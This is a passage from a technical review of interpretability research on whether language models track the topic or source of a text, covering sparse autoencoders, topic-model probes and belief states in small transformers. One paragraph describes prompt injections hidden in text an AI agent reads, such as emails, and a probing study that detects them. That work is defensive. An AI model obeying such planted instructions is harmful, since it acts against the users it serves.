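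The difference is larger when evidence counts against a feature. Activations can't be negative, so the lowest value a token can give a(t) is zero. With λ = 0.9, the state then falls by 10%, whether the token is "the" or a word that practically rules out the topic. Under Bayes' rule, "the" would leave the probability almost unchanged and the other word would cut it sharply. Each state also depends only on its own feature's activations, so evidence for one topic can't make another topic's state fall faster.

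The new activations could still follow a posterior if the language model had already computed one, but averaging them would distort it. If the model's probability for a topic jumped from 0.05 to 0.95 at one decisive token and stayed there, an averaged state with λ = 0.9 would take 28 tokens to pass 0.90. Researchers looking for signs of a posterior should therefore examine a(t), or the projection p, before h(t).

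### Where slow features fire and what they respond to

Luo and colleagues divided the features into five groups by λ and compared the kinds of word each group fired on. Faster features tended to fire on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Other studies have found that models collect information about the preceding text at such tokens, so slow features may fire where the model has just summarised a stretch of text. But an estimate of the document's topic should be available at every token, so the activation of a feature that fires mainly at commas and full stops can't be that estimate, though it could reflect the estimate at those points.

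To test how well people could interpret the features, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from its strongest examples, then predict from the description where it would fire. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of features scored 0.79 and the fastest half scored 0.89. On Pythia, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. The test used the new activations at individual tokens, which is a poor fit for slow features because a description such as "cosmology" may be accurate for the whole passage without indicating which tokens activate the feature.

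The published examples of slow features are mostly topics, such as cosmology, ethnic conflict, muscle cars and Banach spaces. None is a language or a genre. Some phrases that help identify a document's source, including "U.S. Pat. No." and the standard wording of software licences, activated fast features instead. The published examples were selected and have explanation scores above 0.85, so they may not be typical.

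### Predicting the subject of spliced exam questions

Luo and colleagues tested whether the slow states track a text's subject. They joined equal-length segments from different subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at each token. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a token from a given subject above a token from another, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma. The averaged versions apply the update rule to an ordinary SAE after training.

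| Representation | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.52 (random 1%) | 0.79 | 73% |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 (random 1%) | 0.91 | 33% |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with learned λ | 0.56 (slowest 1%) | 0.81 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | 0.80 (slowest 1%) | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features (164 features) did almost as well as the whole dictionary, and nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels. So λ is a good way to find features related to a text's subject without labels.

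But when the probe could use every feature, a plain average of ordinary features did better than the Persistent SAE, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.83. An average combines cues from many words, as a word count does, so it could reveal the subject even if the hidden state at each token reflected only the current word. A probe that succeeds on h therefore doesn't show that the language model keeps an estimate of the subject. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the information in a few features and still reconstructs the activations well.

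### What the language model retains

The new activations can be used to separate the language model's memory from the dictionary's. In one sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the average cosine similarity between the slow features' states in Gemma was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the new activations of the same features, the difference was only 0.03. This is a single sequence, but it suggests the steadiness comes mainly from the averaging. Across many texts, the slow features' new activations also changed more from token to token than an ordinary SAE's activations did.

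However, the dictionary's memory is too short to explain persistence over hundreds of tokens. The slow features listed for Gemma have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, so the effect of one activation halves every three to eight tokens. For those listed for Pythia, it halves within about two tokens. Even with a λ of 0.92, less than 2% of the effect remains after 50 tokens. A longer-lasting signal must come from much slower features than these or from repeated activation, either because the text supplies new cues or because the model's hidden states retain the old ones.

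A test on prompt injections comes closest to separating these two possibilities. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Luo and colleagues had Gemma read records of another model's work as an agent. At the end of each text that might contain an injection, they trained a probe to detect whether it did, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the agent never completed the malicious action.

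The slow states kept a clearer signal at long distances than the fast states or the ordinary SAEs, whose accuracy fell towards chance. Much of that signal probably came from new activations, because the listed features decay quickly. This is some evidence that Gemma itself carried the information forward, although the later text could still contain traces of the injection, such as a remark by the agent about a suspicious instruction.

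In another experiment, Luo and colleagues followed 256 tokens of exam questions with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature that had fired on the questions, they identified the features that usually fire near it. These nearby features were more active when the new document was on the same subject, for up to 256 tokens into it. But a document on the same subject could activate these features on its own, so the neutral-sentence test described for genre would better test whether activity carries over from the questions.

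### Temporal SAEs and features that outlast their text

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary that favours steady features but has no memory of its own. In a Temporal SAE, 20% of the features are "high-level" and must reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can by themselves. The other 80% fill in the rest. Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts and adds a loss for each pair i:

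−log [ exp(s(i, i)) ÷ sum over j of exp(s(i, j)) ]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level features at the second token of pair i and those at the first token of pair j. The loss is low if a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the features could satisfy the loss by staying constant everywhere. (The full loss includes a second term with the two tokens' roles reversed.)

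Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state, so a lower score means a smoother feature. The high-level features scored 0.09 in Pythia and 0.10 in Gemma, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 for the low-level ones. Since the loss rewards steadiness, these scores don't show that the model's own variables are equally steady. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found the same result for Gemma, but in Pythia the high-level features were less smooth, at 0.18 compared with 0.11. The two groups also didn't differ clearly in R, so fixing the share of slow features in advance may not separate them reliably.

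The contrastive loss helped the features capture meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a simple penalty on differences between adjacent tokens, probes that used five features became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying a question's subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, then plotted the eight most active features in Gemma. Many changed sharply at the boundaries between sections, but some stayed active in later, unrelated ones. The researchers suggest that the model may retain context from earlier sections. A Temporal SAE reads one hidden state at a time, so the dictionary can't be the source of any carry-over.

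A posterior estimate would produce some carry-over if the model treated the joined texts as one document. The first sentence of a letter shouldn't erase all the evidence from a long passage of biology before it. However, several of the features have broad labels, such as formal language or numbers and quotations, and may have been responding to the later text. Running each later section by itself would show how much of the activity depends on what came before.

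### Features whose meaning changes with the text

A feature can also stay active over long spans without having a fixed meaning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. Researchers had been unsure whether these features were artefacts of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned very few dense features, so the density seems to come from the language model.

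Some dense features track the distance from the start of the text. This distance doesn't indicate what kind of document it is, but a model could use it to convert an average of the evidence into a total. Other dense features, mainly in the middle layers, stay active over long runs of text about a particular idea, which differs from text to text. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding features. For example, features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 point in nearly opposite directions. In one text they seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare and a press conference.

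To test whether these features affect the output, the researchers steered the model towards each feature in a pair. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to passages where the first feature had fired or to passages where the second had. For several pairs, steering reliably shifted the judgment towards the steered feature. For features 7541 and 2009, the judgment was unclear in 4% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts.

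The test itself partly produces the gap in unclear verdicts, since any continuation of the casino text will resemble passages from that text. The successful steering is better evidence that the features have a specific meaning within each text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features could instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

If context-binding features work as they appear to, such a feature would indicate which of a text's topics is currently active, while other parts of the model would have to store what that topic is. A high value therefore couldn't represent the probability that a text is about healthcare, because the same value would accompany a different topic in another text. R could still be high for such a feature, since R measures only how long a signal lasts. A probe trained on topic labels from many documents would probably miss the feature,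 because the feature's relationship to any one topic would largely average out. To interpret the feature's value, researchers would first have to find out what it had tracked earlier in the same text.

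## Topic mixtures recovered from hidden states

A news story can be partly about healthcare and partly about politics, so a single topic label describes it poorly. A model could instead represent the proportion of each topic, such as 70% healthcare and 30% politics. Several studies have tried to recover these proportions from hidden states.

Most studies that recover topic mixtures from hidden states define topics through latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model from the early 2000s. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A geology topic would give high probabilities to "mineral" and "sedimentary". Each document has its own topic proportions, written θ, and a setting called α determines how even they tend to be. To produce each word, LDA picks a topic at random according to θ, then picks a word using that topic's probabilities. Fitting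 LDA to a collection of documents estimates both the topics and each document's proportions.

### From prediction to a hidden variable

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, argue that learning to predict the next word should lead a language model to encode θ. They start from de Finetti's theorem, which came up earlier. If a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that shuffling its words doesn't change its probability, one can describe it as the result of drawing a hidden variable θ and then each word independently given θ. Dividing the probability of n + 1 words by the probability of the first n, and applying Bayes' rule, gives

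p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | θ) × p(θ | text) dθ

This is the mixture formula with an integral instead of a sum, because proportions vary continuously. As in the bag of coins example, a network can make the right forecast without storing a posterior, so the hypothesis still needs testing.

Word order matters in real text, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a document's topics depend little on it, and that some parts of a text, such as the items in a list of fruit, may be exchangeable. This is reasonable for a short article on one subject, but less so for a long one that moves from a company's history to a lawsuit, because recent words are then better evidence of the next word's topic than early ones. The theorem also guarantees only that some hidden variable exists, which may not correspond to LDA's topics.

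### The average of a posterior and its spread

Because θ is a set of proportions, its posterior is a distribution over possible proportions. The average of this distribution gives the expected share of each topic, and its spread measures how uncertain those shares are. In LDA, the integral simplifies to

p(next word | text) = sum over topics of the topic's average share × p(next word | topic)

The spread has dropped out, but it still affects how much the next word should change the estimate. Suppose there are two topics, sport and politics, and all proportions of the two are equally likely in advance. Some words occur in only one topic, while neutral words are equally common in both.

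| Text so far | Average share of sport | Standard deviation | Average after one more sport word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neutral words | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 5 sport words, 5 politics words | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 500 sport words, 500 politics words | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.50 |

All three texts lead to the same forecast for the next word, so a hidden state that stores only the average could still support a perfect forecast. A transformer has little need to store the spread, because its attention heads can collect evidence from the earlier words again at the next position.

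The probe in *Deep de Finetti* can recover only the average. It is a linear classifier whose outputs sum to one, and training minimises

−(sum over topics of θ × log of the probe's output)

If several documents had the same hidden state but different topic proportions θ, the probe's best output for all of them would be their average θ. So even a perfect probe of this kind would not show whether the model represents its uncertainty.

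### Documents with known proportions

Zhang and colleagues first trained two small models on artificial documents whose true topic proportions they knew. They used LDA with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each. One model was a four-layer transformer that predicted the next word, and the other was a small version of BERT, which predicts masked words from the words on both sides. They then trained a probe on 1,000 new documents and tested it on 1,000 more. The table shows how often the probe identified a document's largest topic. A higher α makes the proportions more even and the task harder.

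| Source of the estimate | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA fitted to the documents | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Word vectors trained with the probe | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| Next-word transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |

The transformer did fairly well, but the word-vector baseline did better at every setting. The baseline learns a vector for each word together with the probe and uses no language model, so its success means that a probe can work out the topic proportions from the individual words.

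Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could infer topics from vectors that only identified each word. They generated five datasets, each from a different set of topics, and trained a transformer on each. They then trained probes to recover the topics of every dataset from every transformer's hidden states. If word identity were enough, the probes should have been accurate for every combination of dataset and transformer. But accuracy was high only when a transformer processed documents with the topics it had been trained on. BERT showed the same pattern less clearly.

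This control shows that training shaped the hidden states around particular topics, but it doesn't show that the transformer computes a posterior. A network could pass by giving words from the same topic similar vectors and averaging those vectors. There is evidence that models learn such vectors. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) fitted LDA to Wikipedia and found that BERT's vectors were more similar for words from the same topic than for words from different topics. The difference was larger in models trained on documents generated by LDA.

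### Newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

Nobody knows the true topic proportions for real text, so Zhang and colleagues used LDA's estimates as the target. They fitted LDA with 20 or 100 topics to posts from 20 internet newsgroups and to Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. They averaged each language model's final-layer vectors over each document. The table again shows how often the probe identified the largest topic.

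| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

Training clearly makes topics easier to recover. But LDA calculates its proportions from word counts alone, so any representation that preserves enough information about the words could score well. An untrained GPT-2 reached 58.1% on Wikipedia. The natural-text experiments did not include the word-vector baseline that did well on artificial documents. Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but scored about the same, and earlier layers did as well as later ones. Both results are what one would expect if the probe relied mostly on word content. The Wikipedia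 test set had only 60 articles, so one article changes a score by 1.7 percentage points.

In another test on the newsgroup posts, the researchers trained a separate probe at each of 100 relative positions in a post, using the hidden state of a single token. The probes were more accurate at positions where GPT-2's predictions were better, and those predictions tended to improve through the post. In a regression over 701,243 tokens that controlled for position and document, GPT-2 also predicted words slightly better where the probe had identified the right topic.

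A single token's state can reveal the topic of a whole post only if it has collected information from other words, so the single-token result is better evidence than the averages. The improvement with position would fit an estimate that accumulates evidence, but also a state that contains traces of more and more words.

### Topic information in an LSTM

An LSTM, a common type of language model before transformers, processes one word at a time and passes a hidden state forward. The model can't attend to earlier words, so any topic information that affects later predictions must be in what it passes forward. Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, probed LSTMs to find out why adding a topic model didn't improve their predictions.

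On Associated Press news, a standard LSTM had a perplexity of 53.5, while TDLM, a comparable model with a topic component, had 53.7. Earlier papers had reported improvements from topic components partly because their standard LSTMs were given only the current sentence. Giving one LSTM the whole preceding document lowered its perplexity from 65.0 to 56.5, and adding topic components lowered it almost no further.

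The probe was a linear regression that predicted TDLM's topic proportions, on a logarithmic scale, from the LSTM's hidden state. Zheng, Vafa and Blei recorded both every 30 words and calculated the proportions only from the words so far. On held-out news text, the probe explained 62% of the variance in the proportions, compared with 13% for an untrained LSTM. On three other collections, it explained 35% to 40%, compared with 2% to 7% for the untrained LSTM. It identified TDLM's largest topic in 34% of the news sequences, compared with 4% for the untrained LSTM.

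The target is closer to a running estimate than the whole-document proportions in *Deep de Finetti* are. But an untrained LSTM is a weak baseline. A network also learns during training what to retain from earlier words, so a trained LSTM that kept a rough record of recent vocabulary would beat the baseline too. The result also depends on the topic model that supplies the target. The probe explained only 23% of the variance on the same news text when the target came from TopicRNN, whose topics were mostly incoherent.

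### Tests that include the spread

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), a follow-up to *Deep de Finetti*, argues more generally that a hidden state should contain a summary that gives the same forecast as the full sequence, as the two counts did in the coin example. It states that for exchangeable data, a summary that always gives the right forecast for the next item also determines the full posterior, including its spread.

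The first two rows of the sport and politics table are a counterexample. Both texts have ten words and lead to the same forecast, yet their posteriors have different spreads. The statement holds if the summary has to predict all later items together, but a language model's loss scores one token at a time.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 500 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with its own unknown mean and variance. The best prediction was the average of the numbers so far, so encoding the variance did not seem directly useful for the task. Probes still recovered both the mean and the variance of the posterior, including on sequences with a very different typical mean. The higher moments, which describe the posterior's shape in more detail, were harder to recover, and a probe with a hidden layer did better on them than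 a linear one.

However, this test can't distinguish uncertainty about the mean from the variance of the data. After 500 numbers, the standard deviation of the posterior for the mean is about 1/22 of the standard deviation of the numbers, so a network that tracked only how variable the numbers were would also pass. Researchers could instead apply one probe to sequences of 10, 100 and 500 numbers with the same variability. If the network represents uncertainty about the mean, the probe's estimate of uncertainty should shrink as the sequences get longer.

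In the study, after the network had read ten numbers, probes could recover the sequence's average and standard deviation from the hidden state, but the only individual number they could recover exactly was the tenth. The network apparently stored a summary instead of the full list. The word-based explanation of the topic results would not require such a summary.

In another experiment, each sequence consisted of points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. The posterior assigns a probability to every rectangle, so recovering all 784 probabilities would also recover the uncertainty. For equally spaced rectangles, the probe's top choice was right 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. But its squared error was more than 20 times higher after 20 points than after 50, and uncertainty matters more at 20 points because more rectangles are still plausible. The higher error may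 be due to the probe itself, which had only about 24 training sequences per rectangle. The study also probed sequences from hidden Markov models, in which the hidden cause can change at every step.

### Known topics and new ones

Even on the same kind of data, models may infer different hidden variables. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained small transformers on documents that each had a single topic and no meaningful word order. One good strategy is to learn all the training topics and compute a posterior over which one the document has. Another treats the document's word frequencies as unknown and estimates them from the text so far:

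p(next word) = (times the word has appeared + 1) ÷ (words so far + vocabulary size)

This forecast exactly equals the posterior mean for a new topic if all possible word frequencies are equally likely in advance. It depends only on the word counts.

With a vocabulary of 64 words, transformers matched the first strategy when trained on 32 topics and the second when trained on 8,192. The theory predicts a switch to the first strategy once the number of training tokens exceeds the number of topics times the vocabulary size, or about 524,000 tokens for 8,192 topics. Experiments with different numbers of topics and vocabulary sizes agreed with this prediction.

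Cagnetta and Christensen compared forecasts and did not probe activations, but their result suggests that a large model might recognise a common topic as one it has learned, and handle a rare one by tracking the words in the document. If so, a probe that assumes a fixed list of topics would suit common topics better than rare ones.

### Subjects and themes in newer models

Recent studies of larger models mostly use a single subject label for each text, as the work on slow features and exam subjects did. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues gave scientific abstracts from six fields to 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and recorded the hidden state of each abstract's last token. For most pairs of fields, a flat boundary could completely separate the two sets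 of states in the later layers. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering.

Saglam and colleagues also masked rarer words, which tend to be technical. Most pairs remained highly separable until the masking threshold reached 50% to 60%, so the separation doesn't depend on a few keywords. The remaining words could still differ in frequency between fields. Longer vectors also make separation easier, as the researchers note when comparing larger and smaller models. They removed papers listed under more than one field to keep the labels clear, but those papers could have tested whether the states represent proportions.

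In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of activations at each layer differed between questions about mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities. The pattern appeared in four models and largely remained after further training. But this measure reduces a vector to one number and can't show how much of a text belongs to each subject.

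In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) estimate topic proportions by running LDA on dictionary features from Gemma 2 9B instead of on words. For each document, they count the tokens on which each feature is strongly active. On congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the resulting topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with topics from ordinary LDA. On poems and short Reddit comments, almost none did. Word-based LDA may therefore be a poor target for probes on such texts, since it misses themes that the model's features capture. But LDA calculates the proportions from feature counts over the whole document, so the method doesn't show that Gemma stores them at any token.

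The researchers also steered Gemma by combining the directions of a topic's features. With a sports topic, weak steering produced text about a place's history, and stronger steering produced text about basketball. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that dictionary features are components of themes, not directions for steering. Like Lubana and colleagues, they treat an SAE's activations as the single most probable set of values under an assumed model, in this case a version of LDA for continuous vectors. The activations would then be a best guess about the themes present, with no measure of its uncertainty.

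## Small transformers for which the exact posterior is known

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for natural text. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves, as with the artificial LDA documents. If they know every probability in the generating process, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact posterior after each token and compare it with a model's forecasts or activations. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels".

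### Hidden Markov models

Many of these experiments use hidden Markov models (HMMs). At each step, an HMM stays in its current hidden state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities, and emits a token whose probability depends on the states involved. An observer who knows all these probabilities but sees only the tokens can compute a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

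Let b be the row of current probabilities, and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token x. When token x arrives,

new b = b × T(x) ÷ sum of the entries of b × T(x)

The hidden state of an HMM can change at every token, whereas a document's source stays the same. A fixed source is still a special case of an HMM. If the states form two groups with no path between them, the process stays in the group where it starts, and that group is the source.

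### One update by hand

Suppose source X emits "a" with probability 0.75 and "b" with probability 0.25, source Y does the reverse, and each is equally likely to produce a sequence. Each "a" multiplies the odds for X by three, so the probability of X is 0.75 after one "a" and 0.90 after two.

Now suppose the process has a 10% chance of switching between X and Y before each token. The observer has to allow for a switch before using the second "a", so the probability first falls from 0.75 to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The token then raises it to only 0.88.

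| Token | Probability of X, fixed source | Probability of X, source can switch |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "a" | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| "a" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| "a" | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| "b" | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The final "b" cancels one "a" if the source is fixed, but strongly suggests a switch if the source can change. With a source that can switch, even an endless run of "a" would never raise the probability above 0.95. A network that correctly tracks a changing state therefore hasn't been shown to accumulate evidence about a fixed one.

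Agarwal and colleagues found that LSTMs could accumulate evidence about something fixed but failed when the hidden state kept changing, while transformers did both tasks. On new HMMs, described at the start of each sequence, the transformers' forecasts differed from the exact ones by only 0.00011 nats of KL divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities.

### Inferring which process wrote the prompt

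In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given several names, each followed by a nationality, a model can supply the nationality for a new name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the examples help the model identify the kind of document it is reading, such as a short biography, and that it then continues that kind of document.

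In their theory, the world writes each training document by drawing a concept from a prior and then producing the whole document from an HMM whose transitions depend on that concept. A model that fits this training distribution exactly must make the forecasts that the mixture formula gives. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one is

prior odds × exp(n × r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative for every rival, their weights shrink exponentially and the forecast approaches that of the true concept.

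Prompts don't look like training documents. A biography rarely jumps from a nationality straight to another person's name, and each such jump is misleading evidence that could favour the wrong concept. The theorem therefore requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh a bound on the errors at the jumps. It also assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in training, that this concept gives every transition some probability, and that the separator between examples isn't much more typical of one concept than another. Under these conditions, the model's top prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't establish whether the model's probabilities are right after five examples.

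Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally common concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 ten-token examples.

| Model | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
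| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

In-context learning failed after training on a single concept or on random transitions, and when prompts came from concepts absent from the training data. All three failures fit a model that selects among sources learned in training. GINC has only five HMMs, which a network can learn during training, so the LSTM's success there need not conflict with the failure that Agarwal and colleagues report.

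The evidence for an accurate posterior is weaker. Reordering the same four examples changed the 4-layer model's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this change may be justified, because reordering changes the jumps between examples, but the examples provide the same evidence about the concept in any order. Accuracy also depends only on the top prediction, so a model could score well with badly calibrated probabilities.

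### Forecasts that match the exact posterior

Riechers and colleagues made a stricter comparison using the bag of coins described earlier. They calculated the lowest possible loss at every position and checked whether trained transformers reached it.

Suppose the bag holds coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and the test sequence comes from the fair one. The loss of a model that infers the coin should rise before it falls, a pattern that is hard to match by accident. Before the first flip, the best forecast is 0.50 for heads, and the expected loss is 0.693. After one head, the 75% coin becomes more probable, so the forecast rises to 0.58 and the expected loss on the fair coin rises to 0.707. The transformers' loss rose and then fell as predicted.

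The calculation also shows how long uncertainty about the source can last. With three coins, the excess loss on the fair coin eventually falls exponentially. With very many coins whose biases are evenly spaced, the average excess is about 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips, or 0.05 after 10 flips and 0.005 after 100.

Without a marker at the start of each sequence, the transformers could not even approximately fit the first few positions, where the prior matters most. Riechers and colleagues think the marker gives attention a position to put weight on when the sequence has provided little evidence.

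Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether small transformers can infer which class of rule produced a whole sequence. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a hidden function on 16 symbols. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15. Otherwise it is a random one-to-one mapping. Any single input-output pair fits some rotation, so the first pair leaves the probability of a rotation at 0.5. A second pair that fits the same rotation is 15 times as probable under that class, which raises the probability to 0.938, and a third raises it to 0.995. A pair that doesn't fit the rotation lowers the probability to zero.

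When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned the task, and the entropy of its forecasts was off by 0.12 bits on average. When each sequence used new names for the symbols and listed their order in a header, the entropy error was 1.28 bits, and the implied probability of a rotation was off by 0.92 on average. Models up to 112 times larger also failed on arithmetic tasks of this kind. On functions that return every symbol to itself when applied twice, which a model can recognise without arithmetic, the entropy error was about 0.01 bits with either kind of token.

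Renaming the symbols doesn't change the answer Bayes' rule gives, so the accuracy of a network's posterior is apparently limited by how well the network recognises the evidence. Similarly, a language model inferring a document's source might weigh the vocabulary correctly but miss a pattern in the numbers.

Dalal and colleagues calculated the implied probability from the forecast by inverting the mixture formula. Their result shows that the output changes by the right amount, which is the last of the five marks of an estimate. It does not show that any internal variable holds the posterior.

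### A linear map to the belief state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a transformer. They used an HMM called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

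They trained a four-layer transformer on ten-token sequences, ran it on every possible input, and calculated the exact belief state for each one. They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in the belief state. Its mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02. The exact beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner per hidden state, and the regression's estimates reproduced it.

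Several controls support the result. The error fell during training, as the model's forecasts improved. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so regression can't extract the fractal from just any set of activations. Still, only 59,049 ten-token sequences exist, and the transformer was probably trained on most of them, so most of the 80% was new only to the regression.

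Mess3 also has a property that makes the result less surprising. From the probabilities above,

p(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × p(state A)

Each belief is thus a rescaled forecast, and any model that predicts Mess3 well must have the belief in its output.

A second process avoids this. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An ideal observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. The regression failed on each layer alone but worked when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all layers. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the recovered beliefs (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit forecasts explained 31%.

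The transformer therefore kept information that it didn't need for its next forecast. However, joining layers gives the regression more numbers to fit, and this process has at most 2,046 inputs of up to ten bits. If large models also spread a belief over several layers, a probe or SAE on one layer would capture only part of it.

A probe might also recover a belief state from a record of recent tokens alone. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) tests for this using the last eight tokens as a baseline. Linear probes on the paper's small trained models recovered the belief state better than that baseline and better than probes on an untrained network.

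Shai and colleagues fitted probabilities, whereas the theorem by Liu and colleagues described earlier predicts log posteriors. These grow differently as evidence accumulates. In the fixed-source table, the fourth "a" raises the log-odds by 1.10, just as the first did, but it raises the probability only from 0.96 to 0.99. A feature that levels off in a long French text could therefore still represent the probability of French, and its early rise would be the informative part.

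### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is recursive, because each belief depends on the previous one, but attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this. The attention head adds up the correction that each token would justify by itself:

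belief after attention = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The attention head's weights depended almost entirely on distance, decaying as (1 − 3x)ⁿ for a token n steps back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. A token's relevance declines at exactly this rate, so the transformer had learned from its data how quickly to discount older tokens.

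In the switching example, each "a" by itself raises the probability of X by 0.25, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step. After four "a"s in a row, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) = 1.24, which can't be a probability. The MLP after attention maps such values close to the exact belief.

The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above one third. A token's effect should then alternate in sign with distance, which one head can't produce because attention weights are never negative. Models with one head did worse in this case, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This confirmed prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit alone.

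For a fixed source, which Piotrowski and colleagues didn't study, their formula implies that a token's contribution should not decay. Each "a" adds 0.25 and each "b" subtracts 0.25, so the sum depends only on the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s. The log-odds is 1.10 times the same difference, so an MLP could turn the sum into the exact posterior. This makes a fixed source easier in principle than a changing state. The remaining obstacle is that attention averages its inputs, as in GPT-2 Small, and so loses the total.

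### A planted variable in natural-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) applied these methods to text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 documents of 256 tokens, steering it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours, so each lasted about 20 tokens on average. The text looked ordinary, but an observer with access to the steered model could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions.

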